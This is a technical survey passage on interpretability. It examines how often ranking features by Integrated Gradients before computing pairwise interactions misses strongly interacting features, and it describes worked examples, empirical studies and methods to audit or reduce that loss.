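Whether heredity holds can depend on the baseline. For F = 3x₁x₂ and an input of (2, 2), neither feature has any effect alone when the baseline is (0, 0), so the whole change of 12 is an interaction. When the baseline is (1, 1), each feature alone adds 3 and their interaction adds another 3.

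Ranking by Integrated Gradients depends on strongly interacting features having large total scores. This is not quite the same as heredity, because the scores already include part of each interaction. In 3x₁x₂ with a baseline of zero, heredity fails, but both features still get substantial scores. In "exclusive or", each feature alone raises the output by 1, so strong heredity holds, yet both features score zero when both are on.

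A method has the sure screening property if the probability that it keeps every important feature approaches 1 as the amount of data grows. Fan and colleagues prove that their method, which does not assume heredity, has this property under conditions that include a minimum signal strength. No such guarantee is possible for Integrated Gradients across all networks, as the "exclusive or" function shows.

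### Evidence from language models

In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) report that interactions in language models are often hierarchical, meaning that important interactions tend to contain smaller sets of features that are also important. They tested this on 20 samples from two tasks. In one, DistilBERT judged the sentiment of film reviews of 256 to 512 words. In the other, CLIP, a model that matches images with text, compared pictures with captions, using 60 to 85 image patches and words as features.

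They masked many different combinations of features and used the outputs to estimate a coefficient for each important set of features. A single feature's coefficient is half its average effect over all combinations of the other features, ignoring the sign. A pair's coefficient is a quarter of its four-term difference, averaged in the same way. They listed the sets with the k largest coefficients and checked whether the subsets of each set were also listed.

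| Measure | What it requires of a listed pair | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Direct subset rate | Half credit for each of its features on the list | Above 80% |
| Staircase rate | At least one of its features on the list | Nearly 100% |
| Strong hierarchy rate | Both of its features on the list | High, but falls somewhat as the list grows |

The 80% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because single features on the list count as successes too. Their only smaller subset is the empty set, which represents the average output and is usually on the list. A list containing the empty set, 79 single words and 20 pairs would have a direct subset rate of 80% even if none of the words in the pairs were listed individually.

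The staircase rate rules out that extreme case, because a rate near 100% means that almost every listed pair includes at least one listed feature. The results therefore support something like weak heredity more firmly than strong heredity, and suggest examining the top features' interactions with lower-ranked ones.

These coefficients measure average effects, which can differ from a feature's effect when it is switched on alone. The table compares two functions, with both features going from 0 to 1 and the coefficients shown without their signs:

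| Function | Effect of x₁ alone | Coefficient of x₁ | Coefficient of the pair | Integrated Gradients score of x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x₁x₂ | 3 × 0 = 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Exclusive or | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

A high hierarchy rate doesn't show that interacting features have visible effects when switched on one at a time. The product counts as hierarchical even though neither feature has an effect alone. Hierarchy also excludes "exclusive or", where each feature has a clear effect alone.

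When a function is a sum of single features and products of two different features, and each feature goes from 0 to 1, a feature's Integrated Gradients score is exactly twice the size of its coefficient, so ranking features by the absolute size of either gives the same order. In real networks the two rankings can differ, because Integrated Gradients depends on intermediate inputs that masking never produces.

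The evidence is also narrow. DistilBERT and CLIP are small by current standards, and neither generates text. The search continued until the coefficients it found explained more than 90% of the variation in the outputs, so the hierarchy rates don't cover interactions that account for the rest.

ProxySPEX provides some indirect evidence from larger models. It masks random sets of features, fits boosted decision trees to the model's outputs and extracts interactions from the trees. Such trees learn hierarchical functions well, but they did poorly on an artificial function made of ten random five-feature interactions with no smaller ones. On four real tasks, two of which used Llama models, ProxySPEX reproduced the outputs about 15% to 25% better than a linear model with one coefficient per feature. This suggests that many interactions in those tasks were hierarchical enough for the trees to find.

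ProxySPEX can also replace the first-stage ranking when there are a few hundred features. It needs about a tenth as many model runs as SPEX, an earlier method that takes about 20,000 to find interactions of up to five features among 100. When Butler, Agarwal and colleagues used ProxySPEX to choose features to remove, the output changed over 20% more than when they used the linear model's coefficients. This comparison used a linear model rather than Integrated Gradients, but it shows that information about interactions can change which features are worth selecting.

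### How researchers use rankings

Strict screening means ranking all the features, dropping the low-scoring ones and calculating interactions only among the rest. Oh's study of tabular models does this, but its ranking already reflects interactions. Other studies use Integrated Gradients or similar scores more loosely.

**Filtering latents.** Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, studied how Pythia-70M, a small language model, makes verbs agree with their subjects. They estimated the effect of each sparse-autoencoder latent with a 10-step version of Integrated Gradients and kept the latents whose effects exceeded a threshold. They then estimated the connections between those latents and applied a second threshold. This procedure resembles strict screening, but the connections are not joint effects.

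A simpler score would have made the first stage less reliable. Marks and colleagues found that a single gradient underestimated effects in some of the earliest parts of the network, where Integrated Gradients was much more accurate. A threshold high enough to keep the list readable can also leave out most of the behaviour. For sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", Marks and colleagues chose a threshold that left 86 units, few enough for people to label, but those units reproduced only 21% of the model's performance on the task.

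*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) studies subject–verb agreement in Pythia-1b. The model has 131,072 MLP neurons at each token position, which form about 8.6 billion pairs. Each of the paper's causal tests takes a second or two, so testing every pair would take at least 270 years. Ranking all the neurons at one position with Integrated Gradients takes about two minutes, and testing the 1,225 pairs among the top 50 would then take 20 to 40 minutes.

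They took most of their 21 candidate neurons from a ranking by RelP, the gradient method that needs only one backward pass, and added a few by hand. Instead of testing pairs, they tested the group with each neuron left out in turn and removed three that made little difference. The final circuit has 18 neurons and one attention head. Replacing its activations with those from a sentence whose subject had the opposite grammatical number moved the model's verb preference 83% of the way towards the other sentence's. Replacing the activations of all the MLP layers in the relevant part of the network, along with the same head, moved it 88% of the way.

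All 18 neurons were in the top 35 of both the RelP ranking and an 8-step Integrated Gradients ranking, and the two rankings shared 44 of their top 50 neurons. This is weaker support for shortlisting than it appears, because the RelP ranking helped choose the candidates, so a low-ranked neuron had little chance of entering the circuit. The Integrated Gradients ranking served only as a check, but it was too similar to RelP's to be independent evidence.

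The study is more informative about choosing k. Yao and colleagues needed about 555 top-ranked neurons at the subject's position to control at least half of the agreement behaviour after 2,000 training steps, when the model was already good at the task. By the end of training, they needed 31. A k of 50 would have been enough for the final model but far too small for the earlier one.

They also checked whether a mismatch between their two stages affected the ranking. The ranking used zero as the reference value for each neuron, while the causal tests used averages or values from a contrasting sentence. When they repeated the RelP ranking with values from the contrasting sentence, the top 50 neurons were identical and 944 of the top 1,024 were the same, so the mismatch did little harm here.

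In *CIDR*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) look for a minimal set of words whose removal lowers a text classifier's confidence to 0.5 or less. Their first proposition is that every word in such a set has a positive Integrated Gradients score. If this were true, an analyst could safely discard every word without a positive score before forming pairs.

The proof assumes that removing words lowers the output by exactly the sum of their scores. This assumption fails when the removed words interact with the remaining ones. In the min(x₁, x₂) example, x₂ scores zero, but removing it alone reduces the output from 1 to 0. So x₂ is a minimal set by itself, and a filter that keeps only words with positive scores would discard it.

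CIDR does not apply this filter strictly. It forms pairs from all the words, then uses the positive scores to set a limit in its search for the minimal set. Its pair score also mixes interaction with the words' individual effects, because Chen and colleagues add the two words' scores to a fraction of the score each word has when the other is absent. If that fraction is one half and both features go from 0 to 1, the pair score is 3 for x₁ + x₂, which has no interaction, and 1 for x₁x₂.

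**Choosing one feature to investigate.** The leukaemia model that Janizek and colleagues studied has 1,235 features and therefore 761,995 pairs. They used Integrated Gradients to pick out venetoclax, then looked for features that interacted with it, which led them to artemisinin. The interaction tended to be stronger in patients whose cancer cells had higher activity in a particular group of genes, so the pair alone did not fully describe it.

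This use of a ranking needs only one member of the pair to score highly. Finding one feature's partners means computing a single row of the Integrated Hessians table, which takes little compute even with 1,235 features.

**Researchers can group features instead of dropping them.** In *Effective integration of multi-omics with prior knowledge to identify biomarkers*, Tripathy, Frohock and colleagues (2025) trained networks to recognise Alzheimer's disease from gene and protein measurements in brain tissue. They sorted the genes into 16 biological domains, such as lipid metabolism, with up to 2,675 genes each. To study interactions, they summarised each domain as a list of 16 numbers, trained a second network on the summaries and applied Integrated Hessians to the domains. They also ranked individual genes and proteins with Integrated Gradients, but did not use this ranking to choose which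 interactions to examine.

Grouping genes into domains reduces millions of possible gene pairs to 120 pairs of domains without dropping any domain. However, an interaction between two domains, such as lipid metabolism and cell death, does not identify the genes responsible, and the analysis no longer shows interactions within a domain.

Some of the domain interactions may also be due to chance. Tripathy and colleagues repeated the analysis ten times with different random starting weights and kept the pairs that ranked in the top 10% at least three times. Sixteen pairs met this threshold, but about eight would have met it by chance if the ten rankings had been random and independent.

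## Which interacting features does the ranking miss?

A ranking by Integrated Gradients can miss a feature whose effects have opposite signs, because those effects cancel in its score. Such a feature can rank last even if it belongs to the strongest interaction in the model. If each feature's effects all have the same sign, selecting features by rank loses only weak interactions. Integrated Gradients also gives a score of zero to any feature at its baseline value, and Integrated Hessians gives such a feature no interactions either. Nobody appears to have measured how often the ranking misses strong interactions in trained networks, but studies of other rankings suggest that the losses can be large.

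### When screening is safe

A feature's Integrated Gradients score φᵢ is the sum of its row in the Integrated Hessians table:

φᵢ = Γᵢᵢ + Σ Γᵢⱼ, summed over every other feature j

Butler and colleagues call this marginalization, the statistical term for summing a table over one of its dimensions. If no two entries in the row have opposite signs, their absolute values add up to |φᵢ|, so no single interaction can be larger than the score:

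|φᵢ| = |Γᵢᵢ| + Σ |Γᵢⱼ| ≥ |Γᵢⱼ|

Suppose an analyst keeps every feature with an absolute score above a threshold τ. If |Γᵢⱼ| is above τ and both features' rows meet the condition, then both features' absolute scores are also above τ, so the analyst keeps both features.

Keeping the top k features works the same way. If the rows of the dropped features meet the condition, no lost interaction can be larger than the highest dropped score. Suppose F = 3x₁x₂ + 2x₃ + 0.5x₄x₅ and every feature goes from 0 to 1. Keeping the top three features drops x₄ and x₅, which score 0.25 each. The lost interaction, Γ₄₅, is 0.125.

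The guarantee covers only interactions as Integrated Hessians measures them. For min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3), the row for x₂ contains only zeros and so meets the condition, but the four-term difference for the pair is 1.

An analyst can sometimes know the signs of the table's entries in advance. Every entry is zero or positive if the network has no negative weights between its units and uses SoftPlus throughout, and no input feature is below its baseline value. But ordinary networks have weights of both signs, and checking the entries' signs directly would require computing the full table, which the analyst wanted to avoid.

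Features that have no effect alone can still pass the screen, as both features in 3x₁x₂ do. A ranking based on simpler measurements can miss this pair. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) proves that if neither of two components has an effect by itself, gradients and one-at-a-time measurements are zero for both, whether or not they interact. Integrated Gradients detects this pair because it also measures slopes at points where both features have moved from their baselines.

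### Exclusive or

Cancellation can hide both members of a pair. Take

F = x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ + 0.3x₃

with a baseline of zero and an input of (1, 1, 1). The first three terms compute "exclusive or" when the features are 0 or 1. The table is:

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| x₂ | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| x₃ | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The ranking puts x₃ first, although x₃ interacts with nothing, and the two interacting features tie for last. If this were part of a model with 1,000 features, selecting the top k would keep the pair only if k were large enough to include every feature with a nonzero score.

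Janizek and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a network that computes "exclusive or". Integrated Gradients gave identical scores to an input with both features on and an input with both off. Integrated Hessians distinguished the two inputs by finding a negative interaction between the features when both were on.

When a function is made of single features and products of two different features, and every feature goes from 0 to 1, a feature's Integrated Gradients score is the average of the effect of switching it on while all the others are off and the effect of switching it on while all the others are on. In the example, x₁ raises the output by 1 when it is alone and lowers it by 1 when x₂ is on, so the two effects cancel and its score is zero.

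Oh calls a feature "reversed" when the other features change the direction of its effect. One of Oh's test functions is 2x₁ − 3x₁x₂. Changing x₁ from 0 to 1 raises the output by 2 when x₂ is 0 and lowers it by 1 when x₂ is 1. When both features go from 0 to 1, the Integrated Gradients score of x₁ is 0.5, which is smaller in size than its interaction of −0.75 with x₂.

A different path would not necessarily help. The output of "exclusive or" is the same with both features on as with both off, so completeness requires their scores to add up to zero. A method that also treats the two features alike, as the Shapley value does, has to give each of them zero.

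DeepLIFT's RevealCancel rule handles positive and negative contributions separately. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) shows that this rule, unlike Integrated Gradients, splits min(x₁, x₂) equally between the features. But DeepLIFT's scores must also add up to the change in output, so the rule can't give both features in "exclusive or" a positive score.

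Partial cancellation can also cause a loss. The next table replaces the 2 in the example with other values, c, and keeps x₃'s score at 0.3.

| c | Score of x₁ and of x₂ | Γ₁₂ | Does k = 2 keep the pair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.25 | Yes |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | −0.375 | No |
| 2 | 0 | −0.5 | No |
| 2.5 | −0.25 | −0.625 | No |
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.75 | Yes |

At c = 1, the features are redundant, since either one alone raises the output as much as both together. The ranking keeps this pair but misses the pair at c = 2.5, whose interaction is 2.5 times as strong.

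### One feature in two opposite interactions

A feature can also drop out because its interactions cancel each other. For example, take F = x₁x₂ − x₁x₃, again with a baseline of zero and an input of (1, 1, 1):

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| x₂ | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| x₃ | −0.25 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.5 |

Both interactions involve x₁, but x₁ scores zero. With k = 2, the analyst keeps x₂ and x₃, which don't interact with each other, and so finds no interactions, even though the function consists entirely of them.

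This feature is harder to find than those in "exclusive or". Ablation would detect x₁ there, because setting it back to 0 changes the output by 1. In this example, the output stays at 0 with or without x₁, and the slope for x₁ at the input is also zero. But x₁'s partners have substantial scores, so an analyst who examined all of their interactions, including those with dropped features, would find x₁.

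The cancellation is complete only because x₂ and x₃ have the same value. The function equals x₁(x₂ − x₃), so x₁ scales the difference between the other two features. If x₃ were 0.5 instead of 1, x₁'s attribution would be 0.25.

### Cancellation across inputs

Scores can also cancel when an analyst averages them over a dataset. Suppose F = x₁x₂, the baseline is zero, and each feature is independently 1 or −1 with equal probability. Each feature's score is ½ when the signs match and −½ when they differ, so the signed average is zero for both features, while the average absolute score is ½.

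The interaction Γ₁₂ switches between ¼ and −¼ in the same way, so signed averages would miss the pair in the second stage too. Oh therefore reports the average absolute interaction alongside the signed average. In Oh's insurance model, for example, the sign of smoking's interaction effect depends on the patient's body-mass index, so a signed average would understate the effect.

Averaging absolute attributions across inputs can even identify features whose effects cancel on individual inputs. The table lists the four possible inputs to "exclusive or", without x₃ and with a baseline of zero.

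| Input (x₁, x₂) | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Γ₁₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Average absolute value | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

The interaction Γ₁₂ is nonzero only on inputs where both features' scores are zero, so selecting features separately for each input would miss it every time. If the four inputs are equally common, averaging the absolute scores across inputs before selecting gives each feature 0.25. A feature with a simple effect of 1 would get 0.5 if it were on half the time.

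Individual feature scores can vary between inputs even when the pattern of interactions stays much the same. Butler and colleagues fitted a model to the prices of 416 homes in Taipei and compared three homes chosen at random. The individual scores differed, but the pairwise scores formed similar patterns, in which distance to the metro, the number of nearby shops and latitude appeared to act together. Three homes are too few to generalize from, but the example suggests why selecting features separately for each input could keep a pair for one input and drop it for another.

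### Features at their baseline value

A feature at its baseline value scores zero in both stages, which also hides its interactions with other features. For F = x₁x₂ with a baseline of zero and an input of (1, 0), x₁ differs from its baseline, but the output doesn't change because x₂ is still 0. Both features' scores and Γ₁₂ are zero, although changing x₂ to 1 would raise the output to 1. Oh calls a feature like x₁ "gated", because an unmet condition elsewhere switches off its effect.

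The second stage would find nothing even if it examined every pair, so the ranking isn't the cause of this loss. A test of screening recall would also miss the loss if it took its list of true interactions from Integrated Hessians with the same baseline. The pair would not be on that list, so recall could look perfect.

The problem can be severe when most features usually have their baseline value, as sparse-autoencoder latents do with a baseline of zero and rare genetic variants do with the common genotype as the baseline. If two variants occur independently, each in 10% of people, then each can have a nonzero score in 10% of people, but only 1% carry both, so their interaction Γ₁₂ is zero for the other 99%.

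*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) defines three ways in which a feature can be irrelevant to a function. Changing the feature may have no effect anywhere, it may have no effect near a particular input, or the function's slope with respect to the feature may be zero at that input. An Integrated Gradients score of zero establishes none of these. In the formula for "exclusive or", x₁ scores zero at (1, 1) although the slope there is −1.

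### How often does this happen in trained models?

No published study appears to measure screening recall for Integrated Gradients directly. Such a study would calculate all the interactions in a trained network and count how many of the strongest had both features near the top of the ranking. The available evidence either comes from other rankings or does not count these pairs.

How much screening can lose depends on how heavily the model relies on interactions. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) defines a measure of this reliance for latents. It keeps random subsets of latents and calculates the share of the variation in the model's behaviour that individual effects can't explain. If each feature is kept half the time, that share is 100% for "exclusive or" and a third for 3x₁x₂. Screening can't lose much when the share is low, but the ranking can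 still find interacting features when it is high, as with 3x₁x₂, where both features get substantial scores.

In *EntryPrune*, Zimmer, Okanovic and Hoefler (2024) built a dataset of 20 features to test how some algorithms choose which features to add to a network during training. Six features had linear effects, six mattered only through "exclusive or" combinations, and eight were noise. They reset a feature's weights to almost zero and immediately measured the plain gradients of those weights. The linear features ranked highest, while the interacting ones ranked about as low as noise.

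After training, the interacting features had the highest importance of all, both in a boosted-tree model and on EntryPrune's own measure, which sums gradients over several batches of data. Zimmer and colleagues suggest that the first gradient mostly reflects simple correlations, and that the network needs more training to use interactions.

This tests plain gradients for untrained weights, whereas Integrated Gradients scores features in a trained network. It probably exaggerates the problem for a ranking by average absolute scores, where features that combine through "exclusive or" can score well above noise. A correlation-based screen has a similar weakness. *MCIR* (2026) reports that such a screen recovered only some of the relevant features when two of them acted through their product.

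The closest thing to a recall test for pairs is a soybean study, *Interpretable multi-omics machine learning reveals drought-driven shifts in plant-microbe interactions* (Yoshioka, Debeljak and colleagues, 2026). It combined genetic, chemical and microbial data on 198 varieties, grown with and without watering, and ranked the features by their importance in random forests, which are models made of many decision trees.

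To study individual effects, the researchers used an importance cut-off of 0.01, which kept 159 features. For interactions, they lowered it to 0.001 because features with small effects of their own might still matter in combination. This kept 2,729 features and raised the number of pairs from 12,561 to about 3.7 million. They then raised the cut-off again in steps to see which interactions remained. The table lists the four they discuss by name. Daidzin and GABA are chemicals found around the roots, and *Paenibacillus* and *Rhodanobacter* are bacteria. The last column shows how often each interaction reappeared when they resampled the plants and refitted the model.

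| Interaction | Highest cut-off that keeps it | Reappearances in 100 resamples |
|---|---|---|
| A genetic variant and GABA | 0.01 | 14 |
| *Paenibacillus* and GABA | 0.006 | 3 |
| *Rhodanobacter* and daidzin | 0.005 | 6 |
| *Paenibacillus* and daidzin | 0.003 | 6 |

Yoshioka and colleagues conclude that the main interactions are robust to moderate changes in the cut-off. This result is less reassuring for screening, because the cut-off they used for individual effects would have missed three of the four main interactions.

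Four interactions are too few to estimate recall reliably, especially since the researchers highlighted them partly for their biological interest. The low counts in the last column also leave some doubt about whether the interactions are real, although Yoshioka and colleagues calculate that even two reappearances would be very unlikely by chance. The ranking came from random forests, but the interactions came from boosted trees, which were faster to analyse, so some of the loss may reflect differences between the models.

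**Genes and cholesterol.** Geneticists often choose which genes to test for interactions (epistasis) by each gene's individual effect. In *Gene–gene interaction detection with deep learning* (2022), Cui, El Mekkaoui and colleagues trained neural networks to predict three measures of cholesterol in 424,389 people. They included only 65 genes, each of which earlier research had individually linked to cholesterol, because covering the whole genome would have taken too much computation.

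Of the 19 candidate interactions found, nine also appeared in a separate Finnish dataset of 4,620 people. Features screened by their individual effects can therefore still include some that really interact. Thirteen of the 19 interactions involved the gene *APOE*, so examining its partners would have found most of them.

Cui and colleagues acknowledge that their approach can miss interactions between genes they did not select. The study can't show how many interactions the screening lost, because the networks never received data on those genes.

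**Planted interactions.** The test by Reynolds and Pan is the most relevant evidence on Integrated Gradients itself. In that test, a fifth of the planted interacting variants reached the top 1% of the ranking. A pair is kept only if both its members are, so a cut-off there would have kept at most 10 of the 50 pairs. If one member's selection was unrelated to the other's, it would have kept only about two. Even the top 10% could have contained at most 17 complete pairs.

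Recall appears low from these numbers, but the network may never have learned the missing interactions. Interaction scores for the 50 planted pairs would help settle this, because a pair the network learned should score high even if its features rank low.

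## How can the loss be measured and reduced?

An analyst can measure the loss by scoring every pair of features for a few inputs and checking how many of the strongest pairs the screening step would have kept. To reduce the loss, the analyst can rank features by how much they interact instead of by their attributions. This takes more computation than Integrated Gradients but far less than scoring every pair.

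### Auditing a ranking

An audit has five steps:

1. Choose some inputs at random, perhaps 20, and rank all their features with Integrated Gradients.
2. For each input, compute the interaction of every pair of features, with no screening.
3. List the strongest pairs.
4. For each listed pair, note the rank of its lower-ranked member. The screening step keeps the pair only if k is at least that large.
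5. For each k, plot the share of listed pairs that the screening step keeps. This share is the screening recall.

Suppose the lower-ranked members of the ten strongest pairs have ranks 3, 5, 8, 14, 22, 37, 45, 120, 610 and 900. Recall is 70% at k = 50. Raising k to 100 requires more computation and finds no more of these pairs. Two of the missing pairs have members ranked 610 and 900, too low for a slightly larger k to include, which suggests that cancellation hides them. For comparison, choosing 50 of 1,000 features at random would keep about 0.25% of pairs.

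A longer list of pairs gives a more precise estimate of recall. If the screening step keeps 18 of 20 pairs, the true recall could plausibly be between 68% and 99%. The uncertainty is greater if many of the pairs share a feature.

If scoring every pair of 1,000 features takes too long, the analyst can score only the pairs among 200 randomly chosen features, leaving the others at their input values. Each chosen feature should keep its rank from the full list of 1,000. The subset contains 4% of all pairs. If the model has 50 strong interactions, only about two will fall within the subset, so the analyst would need to draw several.

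The audit also depends on the method that supplies the list of strong pairs. Gao and Sun (2026), in *Beyond Interaction Scores*, tested Integrated Hessians on smooth networks trained on twelve functions with known interactions. The method placed 94% of the true pairs among its top 15. It can miss interactions at kinks, so the list should also include pairs with a large four-term difference.

The list leaves out the interactions of any feature at its baseline value, so the analyst should repeat the audit with several baselines. Oh found that the choice of reference values can change rankings considerably, even when all the values come from real data. On six datasets, Oh ranked features by the effect of replacing them, first with values from any training row and then with values from similar rows. Kendall's tau between the two rankings ranged from 0.47 to 0.82.

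After the audit, the analyst can keep checking by adding some randomly chosen low-ranked features to the top k. With k = 50, adding 50 of the other 950 features raises the number of pairs from 1,225 to 4,950. Each pair that joins a top feature to a dropped one has a 5% chance of being included. If two strong pairs of this kind are found, there are probably about 38 in total. The check is much weaker when both features rank low, as in "exclusive or", because such a pair has only a 0.3% chance of being included.

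### Scoring a feature against all the others

Oh's first-stage ranking treats all the other features as a single partner. For feature i, it calculates

F(input) − F(input with i replaced) − F(only i kept) + F(everything replaced)

This is the four-term difference between feature i and the rest of the input. The replacement values come from rows of training data, and the feature's score is the average absolute difference over those rows.

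For x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ + 0.3x₃, with every feature at 1 and replacement values of 0, the differences are −2 for x₁, −2 for x₂ and 0 for x₃. The two interacting features, which tied for last under Integrated Gradients, now rank first.

Using many rows of replacement values matters because a single row can miss a feature. In x₁x₂ − x₁x₃, replacement values of 0 give x₁ a difference of zero because its two interactions still cancel. With replacement values z₁, z₂ and z₃, the difference for x₁ is (1 − z₁)(z₃ − z₂), so rows in which z₂ and z₃ differ can reveal the feature. Taking absolute values before averaging prevents those rows from cancelling one another.

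With 1,000 features and 100 rows, the ranking takes about 300,000 model outputs. Scoring every pair against the same rows would take about 50 million.

Oh audited this ranking by planting five interacting pairs among 10 to 200 features and training random forests and boosted trees. The top 12 features included all ten interacting features, regardless of the total number of features. With 50 features, screening them before scoring pairs cut the time per input from 41 seconds to 4 and found 71% of the planted pairs, the same as scoring every pair. With 200 features, it found 61%, although all ten interacting features had passed the screen. The remaining errors therefore came from scoring the pairs, and keeping more features would not have fixed them.

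This test was fairly easy because there were 12 places for ten interacting features, and no feature belonged to two planted pairs, so opposite interactions could not cancel. Oh did not test neural networks in this experiment or compare the ranking's recall with Integrated Gradients' recall.

### Pruning larger interactions early

In *META-ANOVA*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2024) score a feature by how much its slope varies when the other features change. They fix the feature's value, calculate the variance of its slope over different values of the other features, and average the result over the feature's own values. If the slope never varies with the other features, the feature has no interactions of any size.

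In the "exclusive or" function, the slope for x₁ is 1 − 2x₂, which changes from 1 to −1 as x₂ goes from 0 to 1. The slope for x₃ is always 0.3. So x₁ and x₂ have positive scores and x₃ scores zero. In x₁x₂ − x₁x₃, the slope for x₁ is x₂ − x₃, which also varies, so x₁ no longer scores zero.

The same calculation works for a pair of features, with their mixed second derivative in place of the slope. If that derivative never varies, the pair does not belong to any larger interaction, though the two features may still interact with each other. For example, the mixed derivative of 3x₁x₂ is always 3, so x₁ and x₂ interact, but not as part of a three-way interaction.

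Meta-ANOVA uses these scores to build up candidates one size at a time:

1. Drop features that have no effect on the output.
2. Score the remaining features and keep those that score at least 10% as much as the highest.
3. Form pairs from the features that remain, score the pairs, and apply a similar cut-off.
4. Form a group of three only if all three of its pairs have survived, and continue in the same way for larger groups.

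A low score early on therefore removes many candidates. In a model with 1,000 features, dropping one feature removes 999 pairs and 498,501 groups of three. Choi and colleagues prove that their estimated scores approach the true ones as the data grows, provided the model approaches a smooth true function.

Choi and colleagues tested Meta-ANOVA on ten artificial functions of ten features each. They measured how often it ranked an interacting pair above a non-interacting one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They report an average of 0.92, compared with 0.95 and 0.96 for two methods that examine a network's weights. Meta-ANOVA needs only the model's outputs, so it also works on other kinds of model. It was perfect on five functions but scored about 0.75 on two others, so it can rank real interactions low.

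On a credit dataset with 61 features, screening cut the time needed to build an interpretable copy of the network from 2,361 seconds to 204. The copy predicted almost as well as the network, so the screened-out interactions mattered little for predictions overall. However, a rare interaction could be crucial for a few people and hardly affect the average.

Screening time grows faster than the number of features. Choi and colleagues describe the growth as linear, but in their timings, screening 300 features took about 21 times as long as screening 50. The scores also depend on the features' units, so Choi and colleagues rescale the features to a common range.

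### Random Hessian-vector products

For neural networks, second derivatives can provide a similar ranking. A Hessian-vector product multiplies the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives, by a list of numbers v, one for each feature, without computing the whole matrix. Zhang and Wang (2026) report in *When Attribution Patching Lies* that this takes about three times as much computation as a single backward pass.

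Suppose a coin flip sets each entry of v to 1 or −1. Entry i of the product is

(Hv)ᵢ = Σⱼ Hᵢⱼvⱼ

Squaring this gives a sum of terms HᵢⱼHᵢₖvⱼvₖ. If j and k are different features, vⱼvₖ is equally likely to be 1 or −1, so it averages zero. If they are the same feature, it is always 1. The average of (Hv)ᵢ² over many random vectors is therefore

Σⱼ Hᵢⱼ²

This is feature i's total squared second derivative. Squares are never negative, so opposite interactions can't cancel.

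For the "exclusive or" function, the only nonzero second derivatives are H₁₂ and H₂₁, both −2. Multiplying the Hessian by any of the random vectors gives squared values of 4 for x₁, 4 for x₂ and 0 for x₃, so a single product is enough to rank the interacting pair, x₁ and x₂, first.

For x₁x₂ − x₁x₃, the first entry of the product is v₂ − v₃. Its square is 0 for half of the vectors and 4 for the other half, so x₁ scores 2 on average. The other two features score 1 each. A single vector could give x₁ a score of 0, but ten vectors would all do so only about once in a thousand tries.

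The total also includes Hᵢᵢ², which measures curvature in the feature alone. To remove it, the analyst can multiply entry i of each product by vᵢ and calculate the variance of the results across the random vectors. Hᵢᵢ adds the same amount to every result, so the variance includes only the interactions.

To make the scores comparable with Integrated Hessians, the analyst multiplies each entry of the random vector v by its feature's change from baseline before taking the product, then multiplies each entry of the result by the same change. The analyst averages these products along the path with the weights −u ln u, using the same v at every point, and then calculates the variance. This variance estimates the sum of Γᵢⱼ² over all the other features j.

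No single interaction can be larger than the square root of this sum, whatever the signs. Dropping only features whose square roots are below a threshold therefore loses no interaction above it, except through sampling error. Integrated Gradients guarantees this only when all the entries in a feature's row have the same sign.

With 20 random vectors and 50 points, the ranking takes 1,000 products, while the full table for 1,000 features takes 50,000. The sampling error in each sum is at most about a third of the sum's size. The ranking is therefore accurate enough to separate strong interactions from negligible ones, but it may not correctly order features near the cut-off.

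The ranking can still favour the wrong features when k is small, because a feature with 100 interactions of 0.1 has the same sum of squared interactions as a feature with one interaction of 1. Like Integrated Hessians, the method requires smoothing for ReLU networks, and it misses interactions at kinks off the path and those of features at their baseline values.

### Growing sets from a few starting points

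*H-Sets* uses the Hessian to build sets of pixels but still picks its starting pixels with Integrated Gradients. It divides the picture into regions and starts from the pixel with the highest Integrated Gradients score in a region. It then adds pixels whose second derivative with that pixel exceeds a threshold, and repeats the search from the added pixels. By default, it builds five sets of up to 2,000 pixel values each for ordinary photographs.

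Only the starting pixel needs a high score, so the set can include interacting pixels that score near zero. But only positive second derivatives pass the threshold. The "exclusive or" pair has a second derivative of −2, so *H-Sets* would not join its two features even if it started from one of them. Redundant features often have negative interactions too.

Choosing the starting pixel with Integrated Gradients worked better than choosing it at random for all eight combinations of network and dataset. The test measured how much accuracy fell when the highest-scoring pixels were replaced with noisy estimates from their neighbours. On the ResNet classifier with ordinary photographs, the score was 0.26 with the chosen starting pixels and 0.17 with random ones. The results show that the ranking leads to regions that matter for the prediction, but the test didn't measure how many interactions the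 search missed elsewhere.

The search took 16 to 46 seconds per photograph, depending on the network, while Integrated Gradients took at most a quarter of a second.

### Repairing the scores

Another approach keeps an attribution ranking but corrects some of its errors. *Greedy PIG* (Axiotis, Abu-al-haija and colleagues, 2023) chooses features in rounds. It runs Integrated Gradients, selects the highest-scoring features, fixes them at their input values, and runs Integrated Gradients again on the rest, so each new score reflects the features already chosen.

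Rescoring the remaining features after each selection can recover a feature whose interactions cancel. For x₁x₂ − x₁x₃, x₁ scores 0 in the first round, and the method selects x₂, which scores 0.5. With x₂ fixed at 1, the function becomes x₁ − x₁x₃, and x₁ now scores 0.5 and comes next. The method also corrects the ranking for min(x₁, x₂) + 0.1x₃ at (1, 3, 1). After it selects x₁, the score of x₂ rises from 0 to 1.

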